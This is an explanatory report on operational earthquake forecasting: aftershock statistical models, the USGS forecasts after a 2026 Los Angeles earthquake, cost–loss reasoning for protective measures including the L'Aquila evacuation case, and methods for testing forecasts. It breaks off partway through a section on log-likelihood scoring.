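# Turning Forecasting Research into Products: Operational Earthquake Forecasting and Its Feedback Loops

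## How a research model becomes an operational earthquake forecast

In operational earthquake forecasting, an official body publishes, in near real time, the probability that earthquakes will strike an area over the coming days, weeks or months. The probabilities come from statistical models of how earthquakes cluster. One earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while, and seismologists can estimate by how much, though nobody can predict exactly when and where the next large one will strike. In a few countries the scientists who develop the models also run the public service, so they can treat a failure or misunderstanding during a crisis as a research problem.

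On Saturday 28 November 2026, the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal earthquake agency, issued an aftershock forecast after a magnitude 5.0 earthquake struck a few miles off Manhattan Beach, on the coast of Los Angeles, at 9:30 that morning. It updated the forecast at about 3:30 the next morning. *Manhattan Beach Earthquake* (Grace L., 2026), an article on the website Baller Alert, gives the updated chances of another earthquake of magnitude 4 or larger: 12% within a day, 33% within a week, 51% within a month and 78% within a year. The chance of an earthquake larger than the first one within a week was 3.8%, down from about 5% on Saturday. A magnitude 4.0 earthquake struck the same area on Thursday 3 December, according to FOX 11's *4.0 magnitude earthquake strikes near Manhattan Beach in Southern California* (2026). This one event tells us very little about whether 33% was right, because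 it would also have been unsurprising if the true chance had been 20% or 60%.

### Forecasts, predictions and warnings

According to USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?*, a prediction must state the date and time, location and magnitude of an earthquake, and no scientist has ever predicted a major one. A forecast gives a probability for a range of magnitudes within a stated region and period. An early warning system sends an alert after an earthquake has begun, and the alert may arrive before the damaging waves do.

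The standard definition of the field comes from *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the report of an international commission that Italy's civil protection department appointed after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. The report defines the field as the procedures for gathering and spreading "authoritative information about the time dependence of seismic hazards" so that communities can prepare for destructive earthquakes. This time dependence separates operational forecasting from long-term hazard assessment, which gives a fixed probability for decades at a time and serves slow decisions such as how strongly to build.

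*Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts*, a review by Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues (2024), explains the words "operational" and "authoritative" in the definition. "Operational" comes from meteorology, where it describes models that run automatically and on time. A model that a researcher runs once for a journal article is not operational, however good it is. "Authoritative" information comes from an official, trusted source with legal responsibility for providing it. A government or similar authority has to grant that status, so a university team's forecast is not authoritative just because its model is better. The review defines operational earthquake forecasting more broadly than the 2011 definition does, as any authoritative application of earthquake forecasting in near real time. This includes the services of Italy, New Zealand and the United States.

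The probabilities are usually small. Jordan (2010), in *Prospects for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, put the short-term probability gain, the ratio of the current probability to the long-term one, at 100 to 1000 in some situations. But the long-term probability of a large earthquake in any given week is so low that even a thousandfold increase can raise it to only a few per cent.

### Two empirical laws and one formula

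Most operational models rest on two regularities that seismologists found in earthquake catalogues, the lists of recorded earthquakes with their times, places and magnitudes. The Omori–Utsu law, which goes back to 1894, describes how aftershocks die away:

N(t) = k / (t + c)^p

Here N(t) is the number of aftershocks per day t days after the earthquake that triggered them. The constant k measures how productive that earthquake is, p measures how fast the rate falls, and c keeps the rate finite at t = 0. Since p is usually close to 1, the tenth day brings roughly a tenth as many aftershocks as the first. The Los Angeles figures show this decay, since a 12% chance per day would build up to 59% over a week if the rate were steady, but the USGS figure for the week was 33%.

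The Gutenberg–Richter law describes how magnitudes distribute themselves:

N(M) = 10^(a − bM)

N(M) is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or larger, a sets the overall level of activity, and b is usually about 1. With b = 1, each one-unit increase in magnitude cuts the number tenfold. Aftershocks become rarer as a sequence ages, but the proportions of large and small ones stay the same, so a large one can still come months later.

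In 1989 Paul Reasenberg and Lucile Jones, both then at the USGS, multiplied the two laws together. The result, the Reasenberg–Jones model, is the simplest model in official use. Reasenberg (1994), in *Computer Programs ASPAR, GSAS and ENAS and APROB*, reprints their paper along with the software. The rate of earthquakes of magnitude M or larger, t days after one of magnitude Mm, is

λ(t, M) = 10^(a + b(Mm − M)) · (t + c)^(−p)

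The letter a has a new meaning here. It sets the number of aftershocks at least as large as the first earthquake. The formula uses only the difference between the two magnitudes, so a magnitude 4 is as likely after a 5 as a 6 is after a 7. To get a probability, a forecaster adds up the rate over the period of interest, which gives the expected number of events, n. If events arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n).

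Reasenberg and Jones also published "generic" California values of a = −1.67, b = 0.91, c = 0.05 and p = 1.08, with time in days. These values can be used to calculate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or larger in the first seven days after a magnitude 7 earthquake. The power of ten is 10^(−1.67 + 0.91), or 0.174, and the integral of (t + 0.05)^(−1.08) from day 0 to day 7 is 5.19. Their product, 0.90, is the expected number of such earthquakes, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.90), or 59%. For the seven days starting one day later, the integral is only 1.87 and the chance falls to 28%.

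| Period after a magnitude 7 earthquake | Expected number, magnitude 6+ | Chance of magnitude 6+ | Chance of magnitude 7+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0.60 | 45% | 7.1% |
| First seven days | 0.90 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Seven days, starting after one day | 0.33 | 28% | 3.9% |
| Seven days, starting after one week | 0.10 | 9% | 1.2% |

Two thirds of the first week's expected earthquakes fall on the first day, so a forecast that arrives a day late has lost much of its use. The formula's results are also close to the Los Angeles numbers. With the generic values, it gives a 31% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 4 or larger, and a 4.4% chance of one of magnitude 5 or larger, in the week starting 18 hours after a first earthquake of magnitude 5.0.

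### Mainshocks and aftershocks are labels given in hindsight

The last column of the table covers earthquakes at least as large as the first, and the everyday terms make it harder to understand. Seismologists call the largest earthquake of a sequence the mainshock, the earlier ones foreshocks and the later ones aftershocks, so nobody can assign the labels until the sequence is over. In March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake off Japan counted as a mainshock for two days, until the magnitude 9.1 earthquake came. USGS uses this case to explain its own forecasts. After the Los Angeles earthquake, Jones told reporters that when a larger one follows, "we change the name and call the first one a foreshock" (Silverman 2026, *Los Angeles earthquake*).

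Mizrahi and colleagues report no known difference in mechanism between foreshocks, mainshocks and aftershocks. Jones also told reporters, in *Aftershocks Appear to Taper Off One Day After the 5.0-Magnitude Quake* (2026), that foreshocks look like any other earthquake, and that about 5% of earthquakes are followed by a larger one within three days. The share depends on the period and distance considered. Mizrahi and colleagues cite a count of earthquakes of magnitude 6 and above worldwide between 1980 and 2019, in which more than 10% were followed by a larger one within 60 days and 100 kilometres.

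An aftershock forecast can mislead people if it covers only smaller earthquakes. Between 1998 and 2016, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued aftershock forecasts that left out the possibility of a larger earthquake. In 2016, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Kumamoto 28 hours after a magnitude 6.5. The agency then stopped giving aftershock forecasts for the first week after a mainshock. The USGS calls its product an "aftershock forecast" because it issues one only after a sizeable earthquake, but it includes the chance of a larger one.

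### Fitting the formula while the earthquakes are still happening

The generic values are medians from 62 Californian sequences between 1933 and 1987, each following an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. Reasenberg and Jones fitted the formula to each sequence separately, and individual sequences differed widely from the medians. For example, after the magnitude 7.1 Loma Prieta earthquake of October 1989, south of San Francisco, the generic values would have given a 67% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or larger in the first week, whereas Reasenberg's fit to about five months of its aftershocks implies 18%.

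Forecasters start from the generic values and move towards the sequence's own values as data come in. They use Bayes' rule, which here is a weighted average that gives a new estimate more weight the more precisely the new aftershocks allow a parameter to be estimated. In Reasenberg and Jones's simulations of a typical Californian sequence, the new data carried more than half the weight within about 24 hours. In *Some Facts about Aftershocks to Large Earthquakes in California*, Jones and Reasenberg (1996) liken the generic model to a climate average, the best description available until one or two days of data show how the particular sequence is behaving.

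The data are worst in those first hours, when most people want the forecast. The waves of a large earthquake and its bigger aftershocks hide the waves of small ones, so the small ones never enter the catalogue. Seismologists measure this catalogue incompleteness with the magnitude of completeness, the size above which they assume the network has detected every earthquake. That threshold jumps after a large earthquake and falls again as the shaking subsides. A forecaster who didn't correct the early counts would conclude that the sequence was weak.

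The USGS avoids the problem by leaving aftershock counts out of its initial forecast, which uses only the mainshock's magnitude and parameters from past sequences in similar regions. Because the forecast depends heavily on the magnitude, the agency waits at least 20 minutes for that estimate to settle. The Los Angeles earthquake was first reported as magnitude 4.7 before the agency revised it to 5.0. With b = 0.91, a revision of that size nearly doubles the expected number of aftershocks.

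### Aftershocks of aftershocks: the ETAS model

Loma Prieta also exposed a weakness in the formula. When Reasenberg fitted it to the whole record, it failed both goodness-of-fit tests, mainly because a magnitude 5.7 earthquake in April 1990 had set off a strong sequence of its own. When he dropped everything after that date, the formula passed one test. When he also dropped roughly the first five hours, where the catalogue was probably incomplete, it passed both. A researcher can trim a record this way afterwards, but a public service operating in April 1990 would have had to forecast the new burst.

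The Reasenberg–Jones model credits every aftershock to one earthquake. The ETAS model (Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence), which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988, lets every earthquake trigger others, much as each infected person can infect more. The rate at time t and place (x, y) is

λ(t, x, y) = μ + Σ k(mᵢ) · g(t − tᵢ) · f(mᵢ, x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ)

The term μ is the background rate, the earthquakes that no earlier one triggered. The sum runs over every earthquake i that has already happened, at time tᵢ, place (xᵢ, yᵢ) and magnitude mᵢ. Each contributes a number of aftershocks k that grows with its magnitude, usually as

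k(m) = K₀ · 10^(α(m − Mr))

where Mr is the smallest magnitude in the model, K₀ sets the general level of triggering and α says how steeply it rises with size. The function g spreads those aftershocks over time, usually by the Omori–Utsu law, and f spreads them over the map, thinning out with distance.

The equation gives the current rate from the earthquakes so far. A forecast for the coming week must also account for earthquakes that haven't happened yet, because one on Tuesday can trigger others on Wednesday. The expected rate has no exact formula, so forecasters simulate the week. The computer draws the week's background earthquakes and the aftershocks of everything already in the catalogue, giving each a random time, place and magnitude from the laws above. It then draws the aftershocks of those earthquakes, and continues until no new ones fall inside the week. This produces one simulated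 catalogue. After thousands of repetitions, the share of simulated catalogues that contain an earthquake of magnitude 6 or larger is the forecast probability. Forecasters need thousands because the events of interest are rare. If the true chance is 1%, a hundred catalogues may well include none with such an earthquake, while ten thousand will include about a hundred, give or take ten.

The simulations take more computing time, but their forecast rises as soon as a large aftershock enters the catalogue, in proportion to the aftershock's size and around its location. The forecast also returns to the background rate as the sequence fades, whereas the simple formula falls towards zero. The simulated catalogues differ widely because a few contain a large aftershock with many aftershocks of its own, so they give a more realistic range for how many earthquakes to expect. Tests are needed to show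 how much better the resulting probabilities are.

ETAS shares the simpler model's main limitation. Both use only past earthquakes as evidence, so neither can give a high probability of a large earthquake that has no smaller ones before it. Mizrahi and colleagues make the same criticism of every model in official use.

### The loop: model, product, use, evaluation

Researchers at agencies and universities build the model by choosing equations and fitting them to an earthquake catalogue, then hand over computer code with a set of parameter values. Putting a model into service is called "research to operations", and it used to be quite informal. Reasenberg's programs of 1994 required a seismologist to pick the usable data by clicking on a graph, and he warned that they were "not intended for production use". The USGS had nonetheless been using them to calculate the probabilities it sent to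 the California Office of Emergency Services and released to the press. *Operational Aftershock Forecasting* (Barall and Van Der Elst, 2025) describes the present system, in which a server continuously monitors the USGS catalogue and publishes forecasts automatically, while analysts check its output and adjust the statistical model.

The agency turns the model's output into a product, and most of the decisions at this stage have little to do with seismology. The USGS issues forecasts for earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above in the contiguous United States and 5 and above in its other states and territories. Each forecast gives probabilities for periods of a day, a week, a month and a year, in a table and an interactive chart with a plain-language commentary. It marks the area covered but does not map where within it aftershocks are most likely.

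Emergency managers, building owners and residents use the forecasts. After Loma Prieta, and again after the Northridge earthquake of January 1994 in Los Angeles, businesses and individuals consulted them to decide whether and when to go back into damaged buildings. Some people misread them. Reasenberg describes one person who heard that there was a 50% chance of a damaging aftershock in the next three weeks and concluded that the three weeks would be safe and the aftershock would come afterwards. Feedback from users consists of reports like this, and it arrives haphazardly. Many responses to an earthquake also don't depend on a forecast. In November 2026 the Los Angeles Fire Department sent out crews from all 106 of its stations to look for damage after the first earthquake and again after the largest aftershock, both times in response to shaking that had already happened.

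Modellers, independent testers and social scientists carry out the **evaluation**. The testers include the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which scores forecasts independently of the people who made them. Evaluators compare forecasts with the earthquakes that followed, or with what users understood, and send back corrected code, new parameter values or better wording. This feedback is called "operations to research".

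The generic Californian values show how slow feedback can be. In 1989, Reasenberg and Jones could check their formula against southern California, where an earthquake at least as large as the first had followed within a week in 5.6% of cases. Their model appeared to agree, but the program behind their probability tables contained an error. It came to light only in 1994, and Reasenberg then told readers not to use the tables. Corrected arithmetic gives about 10%, nearly twice the observed rate. In *Updated California aftershock parameters*, Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues (2018) refitted the model to sequences since 1980 and found lower productivity on average. They wrote that the likely reason was that the 1989 study had omitted sequences with few aftershocks. Changing a from −1.67 to about −2.0 would lower the formula's result to the 5% that Jones quotes to reporters. The generic values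 therefore matched the Los Angeles forecast at 18 hours so well partly by luck, since Jones judged that sequence a little more active than average.

Hardebeck and colleagues also found that no single set of values suits the whole state. Sequences in southern California are more productive than those in the north, and those around Cape Mendocino, on the northern coast, are much less productive than either. The 59% in the worked example would therefore have been far too high for the magnitude 7.0 earthquake that struck off Cape Mendocino on 5 December 2024. USGS's forecast page for that earthquake, *M 7.0* (2025), carries an update from late March 2025.

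## When a better forecast leads to a better decision

Hardebeck and colleagues refitted the Californian aftershock values to make the forecasts more accurate. Greater accuracy helps a resident or an emergency manager only if it changes what that person does. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways in which a forecast can be good. Consistency is how well the published forecast matches what the forecaster believes. Quality is how well the forecasts match what happens. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that people gain by using the forecasts in their decisions.

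Consistency can fail even when the science is sound. In September 2016 a swarm of more than 200 small earthquakes struck near the Salton Sea, close to the southern end of the San Andreas fault. Scientists told California that an earthquake of magnitude 7 or larger had become more likely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Weather reports, but for earthquakes* (2016), the state's emergency office instead announced an increased chance of an earthquake of magnitude 4.3 or larger. It corrected the announcement three days later, after the newspaper asked about it.

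Murphy wrote that consistency directly affects both the quality and the value of a forecast. Murphy also reported that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that when quality is measured in only one way, a forecast that scores better can be worth less to its users.

### The cost–loss rule

The simplest model of a decision has one protective measure and one possible earthquake. The measure costs C and prevents a loss L if damaging shaking occurs while it is in place.

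| | No damaging shaking | Damaging shaking |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | L |
| Action | C | C |

If the probability of damaging shaking is p, doing nothing costs pL on average and acting costs C. Acting is cheaper when pL > C, which is the same as

p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the user's threshold, or break-even probability. L includes only the loss that the measure prevents. An evacuation protects people but does not reduce damage to buildings, so L excludes that damage. Douglas and Azarbakht (2020), in *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, write the same rule as a benefit-to-cost ratio, R = pL/C, and recommend acting when R is greater than 1.

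Suppose a measure costs 10,000 and prevents a loss of 1,000,000, so the threshold for acting is 1%. If a new model moves the forecast from 0.3% to 0.6%, the probability has doubled but the user still does nothing, so the improvement is worth nothing to this user even if 0.6% is exactly right. If the new model instead moves the forecast from 0.8% to 1.2%, the user acts. If 1.2% is right, acting costs 10,000 and waiting would have cost 12,000 on average, so the improvement saves an average of 2,000 each time this happens.

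The log-likelihood score, commonly used to test earthquake forecasts, ranks these improvements in the opposite order. It gives about a third more credit for moving from 0.3% to a correct 0.6% than for moving from 0.8% to a correct 1.2%. The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, ranks them as the user would, but it can mislead in other cases. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) give the example of a true probability of 0.1%, roughly the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. A forecast of zero then gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 0.3%. But a user with a threshold of 0.05% should act, and would do so only on the 0.3% forecast. Serafini and colleagues conclude that the choice of score should reflect the task.

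The rule allows for false alarms. A user who acts a hundred times when the probability is 1.2% spends 1,000,000 and prevents 1,200,000 of losses on average, although about 99 of the hundred actions are unnecessary. This works only if C and L stay the same from one alarm to the next. If people stop responding after the tenth false alarm, the measure prevents less loss and the threshold goes up.

An agency can use the same arithmetic to choose between research projects. An improvement to a forecast has value only when it moves the probability across some user's threshold, and then it is worth the difference between pL and C. Users have different thresholds, so an improvement may matter to only some of them. Before the agency can say which of its model's errors are worth fixing, it has to find out what measures its users are considering and what those measures cost and prevent.

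Those costs and losses are about as uncertain as the forecasts. Woo (2017), in *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, estimates that p could be wrong by up to a factor of ten either way, and L/C by about the same. He proposes that officials sort measures into bands by benefit-to-cost ratio and act according to how confident they are that the ratio is above 1. If a factor of ten is two standard deviations for each quantity, an estimated ratio of 2 gives about 67% confidence that the benefit exceeds the cost, and a ratio of 10 gives about 92%. On these figures, officials would benefit equally from halving the uncertainty in p or in L/C.

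### Evacuation at L'Aquila

General evacuation is among the more expensive short-term measures, and Woo writes that justifying it would take an implausibly large probability gain. Marzocchi and Woo had earlier applied cost–benefit analysis to evacuations around volcanoes, using Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, near Naples, as examples. In *When are mitigation actions warranted*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) extended the method to earthquakes and applied it to L'Aquila, the central Italian city where a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck on 6 April 2009 after months of smaller ones.

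The slides of Zechar, Wiemer and colleagues, in *Predictability experiments of earthquakes in Italy*, set out the inputs. The Reasenberg–Jones model supplied the probabilities, from earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 and above since 1 January 2009. Population figures and a database of buildings turned the probabilities into chances of different numbers of deaths. The measure was to evacuate everyone from buildings in the two weakest classes of the European scale. The threshold was

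C/L = (people evacuated × cost per person per day × days) / (deaths × amount society would pay to prevent one death)

In the slides, evacuation costs €500 per person per day, which covers closed businesses, lost working hours, broadcasting the alarm, and food and lodging. Each death is valued at €1 million. For the earthquake that struck, the model's most probable toll was 430 deaths, with a plausible range of 297 to 596. The actual toll was 309, according to Gulia (2016). At 22:44 on 5 April, a few hours before the earthquake, the calculated probability was below the threshold, so evacuation was not worth its cost.

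The answer depends heavily on the cost of evacuation and the value assigned to a life. In a simplified case, a one-day evacuation of all of L'Aquila's roughly 70,000 residents would prevent 430 deaths. With the standard inputs, C is €35 million and L is €430 million, so evacuation is worth its cost only above a probability of 8.1%. The slides also use cheaper evacuations and a higher value per life. In the simplified case, those inputs give the following thresholds.

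| Amount per death prevented | Cost per person per day | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €500 | 8.1% |
| €1 million | €50 | 0.81% |
| €1 million | €10 | 0.16% |
| €1 million | €5 | 0.08% |
| €25 million | €50 | 0.03% |

At a probability of 0.1%, evacuation is worth its cost only in the last two rows. Five euros a day would hardly feed a person, let alone make up for lost work. Whether to spend €25 million to prevent one death is a political question. Zechar and colleagues write that decision makers should set this figure, which is "often controversial". With the standard inputs, the probability would have had to be about eighty times higher to justify evacuation, so even a tenfold error in the forecast would not have changed the answer.

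van Stiphout and colleagues concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, and that future measures should target the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. Targeting helps because the cost depends on how many people move and the benefit depends on how many of them would have died. If a third of the residents lived in the weakest buildings and all the deaths would have happened there, moving only those residents would cut the threshold from 8.1% to 2.7%. That is still far above 0.1%. The formula also leaves things out on both sides. It counts no injuries, which makes evacuation look worse than it is. It assumes that everyone leaves in time and that a false alarm does no lasting harm to public trust, which makes evacuation look better.

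### Cheaper measures

These figures settle the matter only if evacuation is the sole measure considered. Woo argues that there are many options between evacuating and doing nothing, from earthquake drills and extra instruments, through faster surveys of damaged buildings, to limits on transport and industry. Douglas and Azarbakht quantify some of the cheap ones. Of the six examples below, three are measures that Woo proposed for Emilia, in northern Italy, in June 2012, a month after destructive earthquakes there, and three are Douglas and Azarbakht's own.

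| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restock civil protection supplies | €1,000 | €500,000 | 0.2% |
| Bring in more soldiers and firefighters | €5,000 | €1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| Empty the stocks of a petrochemical complex | €20,000 | €20,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Take down a commercial sign | $20 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| Move a valuable sculpture | $50 | $50,000 | 0.1% |
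| Clear 100 boxes from high shelves | $200 | $10,000 | 2% |

A short-term forecast could reach most of these thresholds, but the estimates are rough. Douglas and Azarbakht worked out their own three from photographs of past damage. For the boxes, they report a loss-to-cost ratio of 20, although their figures give 50. For the sign, they value a life at $1 million and assume that the sign has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting someone and falls whenever the shaking passes a set level. If only one sign in ten fell, the threshold would rise from 0.2% to 2%.

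Douglas and Azarbakht then drew 96 maps of where in Europe such measures would pay before a large earthquake. The maps combine periods of 7 and 30 days, loss-to-cost ratios from 10 to 10,000, three strengths of shaking, and probability gains of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With a ratio of 10 and little or no gain, a measure does not pay. With a ratio of 1,000, a hundredfold gain and a 7-day period, it pays in most of Europe except parts of the north, but that map uses the weakest of the three levels of shaking, intensity V, which people feel but which seldom damages buildings. Damaging shaking is much rarer. Based on the hazard figures they quote for much of Europe, raising the level to intensity VII would divide the benefit by between 6 and 20, unless the loss prevented also rose.

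The size of the gain is also uncertain. Douglas and Azarbakht found published values from about 20 to about 1,000, all from very active regions such as Italy and California, and there is too little research to say whether the gain is similar in quieter regions. They also held the gain constant for the whole period, although it probably falls with time, so their maps may overstate the benefit.

### Should preparedness change from week to week?

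Kelin Wang, of the Geological Survey of Canada, thinks this effort is misplaced. He and G. C. Rogers stated their position in the title of a 2014 article, *Earthquake preparedness should not fluctuate on a daily or weekly basis*. Their opponents Jordan and colleagues accept the main fact behind it, writing in their 2011 report that short-term probabilities can vary by orders of magnitude and still usually stay below 1% per day. Speaking to the Los Angeles Times about the Salton Sea swarm, Wang described such a change as an increase "from 'practically impossible' to 'extremely unlikely'", and not very useful.

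Wang and Rogers also object that people can carry out only a few protective measures in a day, according to the summary of their 2014 article in *On Operational Earthquake Forecast and Prediction Problems* (Kossobokov, Peresan and Panza, 2015). Wang also fears a distraction from work that protects people whenever the earthquake comes. In *Operational Earthquake Prediction* (2013), he complained that prediction "dilutes the important goal of earthquake study", which is to strengthen buildings and other structures. The complaint would apply equally to forecasting if it drew money and attention away from construction.

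Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues (2014), who build and run forecasting systems in the United States, Italy and New Zealand, replied in *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness*. They start from the fact that earthquakes cluster, so the probabilities change whatever anyone decides to do about them. People and organisations constantly make decisions about earthquake risk, over periods from days to decades. Forecasts are meant to inform those decisions, alongside the long-term hazard estimates that guide construction. The scientists would not impose one alarm level on everyone, because thresholds have to be "negotiated among the stakeholders in a specific user group". They also argue that a short-term alert can remind residents of long-term measures they have put off.

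Under the cost–loss rule, a forecast can justify action even when the probability is low. A measure that costs a thousandth of the loss it prevents is worth taking when the probability exceeds 0.1%. James Goltz, a former emergency manager for the state of California, made the same point to the Los Angeles Times. He said most people would not carry an umbrella for a 1% to 5% chance of rain, but missing a magnitude 7 earthquake on the San Andreas fault has very serious consequences.

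The rule does support a narrower version of the objection. Douglas and Azarbakht point out that if a measure already pays at the long-term probability, people should take it without waiting for a forecast. A forecast can change a decision only if the threshold lies between the long-term probability and the current one. The chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or larger on the San Andreas fault is normally about 1 in 6,000 per week. During the Salton Sea swarm, according to the Los Angeles Times, scientists put it at up to 1%. For a measure that would prevent a loss of $1,000,000, the forecast therefore matters only if the measure costs between about $170 and $10,000 a week. A cheaper measure pays all the time, and a more expensive one does not pay even during the swarm.

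The probability gain, sixtyfold in this case, sets how wide that band is, and the absolute probability sets where it lies. A thousandfold gain from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 produces a wider band, but it includes only measures that cost less than a ten-thousandth of the loss, and there may be hardly any of those. A tenfold gain from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would be more useful. An agency that publishes only the gain can therefore mislead people about how many measures are worth taking.

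How long a measure lasts also matters. After the swarm, the Los Angeles Times printed tips that included bolting bookcases to the wall and taking down a collection of plates for a while. Bolts stay in place for years, and at 1 in 6,000 a week, the chance of the large earthquake within ten years is about 8%, eight times the chance in the worst week of the swarm. Bolts that were worth buying during the swarm were therefore already worth buying years earlier. Living without the plates is a nuisance every day, so taking them down makes sense only while the probability is high. The same is true of keeping extra fire crews on duty or people out of a weak building. During the swarm, San Bernardino closed its city hall for two days. The city already planned to leave the building because it was unsafe in an earthquake.

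Wang and Rogers are therefore right about permanent measures, which should not depend on this week's probability, and Jordan and colleagues are right about temporary ones whose cost falls within the band. Strengthening buildings has to pass the same test, and does not always pass it. Douglas and Azarbakht cite a review of 11 cost–benefit studies of earthquake protection, nearly all of them about structural work such as reinforcing buildings. In nine of the studies, some or all of the measures did not pay. Other studies they cite found that extensive reinforcement often fails to pay, or only just pays, except for the most vulnerable buildings and those with many occupants.

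Whether forecasting takes resources from construction depends on budgets. Douglas and Azarbakht leave the cost of running a forecast service out of their calculations because they consider the instruments and staff mostly in place already. An agency that had to cut its building programme to pay for forecasts would have to count that loss as a cost. The claim that alerts act as reminders and Jones's argument that full information makes rumours less likely are both about how people behave. The cost–loss rule assigns no value to a forecast that calms people without changing what they do. The 2011 commission thought such benefits should count and listed psychological preparedness among them.

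Kossobokov and colleagues take a third position, supporting forecasting but doubting that short-term probabilities are reliable enough to use. They prefer alarms that last for months, because people can do more with a longer warning. Since 2005 they have sent the civil protection service of Friuli Venezia Giulia, in north-eastern Italy, a report every two months with maps of expected shaking. Their criticism matters for the rule of comparing p with C/L, which helps only if p is about right. As evidence they cite a test of the Short-Term Earthquake Probability model (STEP), which the USGS once used for daily maps of shaking in California. Over 1,060 days, the maps implied that about 850 cells would experience damaging shaking, and about 100 did. If the forecasts were too high everywhere by that factor, a user with a 1% threshold would have acted at a true probability of about 0.12%. The test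 covers only five earthquakes, and its authors promote a rival method, so the exact factor means little.

### Useful models that are wrong

Edward Field, a seismologist at the USGS, titled a 2015 opinion article *All models are wrong, but some are useful*, a phrase from the statistician George Box. The cost–loss rule shows how a wrong earthquake model can still be useful. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and the model gives 0.3%. A user with a threshold of 1% correctly does nothing, and a user with a threshold of 0.05% correctly acts. Only users with thresholds between 0.1% and 0.3% make the wrong choice, and their mistakes cost fairly little. For example, a user with a threshold of 0.2% and a potential loss of 1,000,000 spends 2,000 to avoid an average loss of 1,000.

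Field tests whether a refinement is useful by calculating the numbers a user would need with and without it, then comparing the results. *Candidate products for operational earthquake forecasting illustrated using the HayWired planning scenario* (Field and Milner, 2018) does this for an imagined magnitude 7.1 earthquake on the Hayward fault, in the San Francisco Bay Area. It uses an ETAS model that includes California's known faults, which operational forecasts have traditionally ignored. Including the faults mattered only for measures of hazard and risk that depend mainly on the chance of large earthquakes. Someone concerned with frequent moderate shaking therefore loses little by using a forecast without faults, even though a modeller may well regard it as wrong.

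They also tried using ShakeMap, the USGS's map of the shaking an earthquake has just caused, as a shortcut that needs no forecasting model on the day. For the Hayward scenario, the map gave a decent estimate of the shaking that aftershocks had a 6% chance of exceeding at each place in the following week. A building owner with a threshold of about 6% could therefore use the map of the first earthquake as a forecast. An owner with a threshold of 0.5% would need a model.

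Speed can matter as much as the choice of model. Field and Milner found that probability gains are highly sensitive to the length of the forecast and to latency, the time it takes to produce the forecast or act on it. With the generic Californian values, a day's delay after a magnitude 7 earthquake cuts the seven-day chance of another at least as large from 10.5% to 3.9%. A user with a 5% threshold should therefore act on an immediate forecast but not on one that arrives the next day. The refit by Hardebeck and colleagues changed the formula's results by a factor of about two, less than the effect of that delay. An agency would help this user more by publishing sooner than by refining the parameters.

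Field and Milner conclude that the value of such products can only be determined for specific uses, and that agencies will rely heavily on user feedback when deciding where to spend money. User feedback so far is fairly general. *The potential uses of operational earthquake forecasting* (Field, Jordan and colleagues, 2016) reports a clear consensus among workshop stakeholders that forecasts could be useful. To apply Field's comparison, an agency would also need to know what each stakeholder would do differently at 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.2%.

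## Testing forecast models on earthquakes that have not yet happened

Seismologists compare a model's forecasts with many earthquakes to find out whether its probabilities are good enough for the cost–loss rule. The comparison is more convincing if the modellers did not know about those earthquakes when they finished the model.

### Retrospective, pseudo-prospective and prospective tests

In a retrospective test, modellers score their model on past earthquakes, sometimes the same ones they fitted it to. The test is quick and identifies models that cannot describe even the past. But a model with enough adjustable parameters can also overfit, matching chance features of one record, such as a swarm that will never recur. It will then score better on past earthquakes than on future ones.

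A pseudo-prospective test is a stricter kind of retrospective test. The modellers fit the model to earthquakes before a certain date, then forecast the later record day by day or month by month, using only the earthquakes that had happened by then. The later earthquakes cannot influence the parameters, but the modellers already know about them and may choose a region or a formula that suits a sequence they remember, or try twenty versions and publish the best. They also use a catalogue that analysts have since corrected and extended, whereas a forecaster working in real time has only the first estimates.

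A prospective test scores a model on earthquakes that happen after the modellers have handed it over. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) points out that this effectively removes the worry about overfitting. Prospective tests are slow because the earthquakes have to happen first.

### Scoring one cell of the map

Testers can compare forecasts only if all have the same form. For California, they divide the state and its surroundings into 7,682 cells, each 0.1 degrees on a side, or roughly 11 by 9 kilometres. A forecast gives the expected number of earthquakes in each cell for each 0.1-unit range of magnitude.

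The traditional score assumes that earthquakes in different cells are independent and that the number in each cell follows a Poisson distribution, the same assumption of random arrival that lies behind the formula 1 − e^(−n). If a forecast gives a cell λ earthquakes and ω occur, the cell's log-likelihood score is

ln P = −λ + ω ln λ − ln(ω!)

A forecast's log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a higher score is better. For example, one model might forecast 0.1 earthquakes in a cell and another 0.2.

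| Earthquakes in the cell | Score of the 0.1 forecast | Score of the 0.2 forecast | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.1, by 0.10 |
| One | −2.40 | −1.81 | 0.2, by 0.59 |
| Two | −5.40 | −4.11 | 0.2, by 1.29 |

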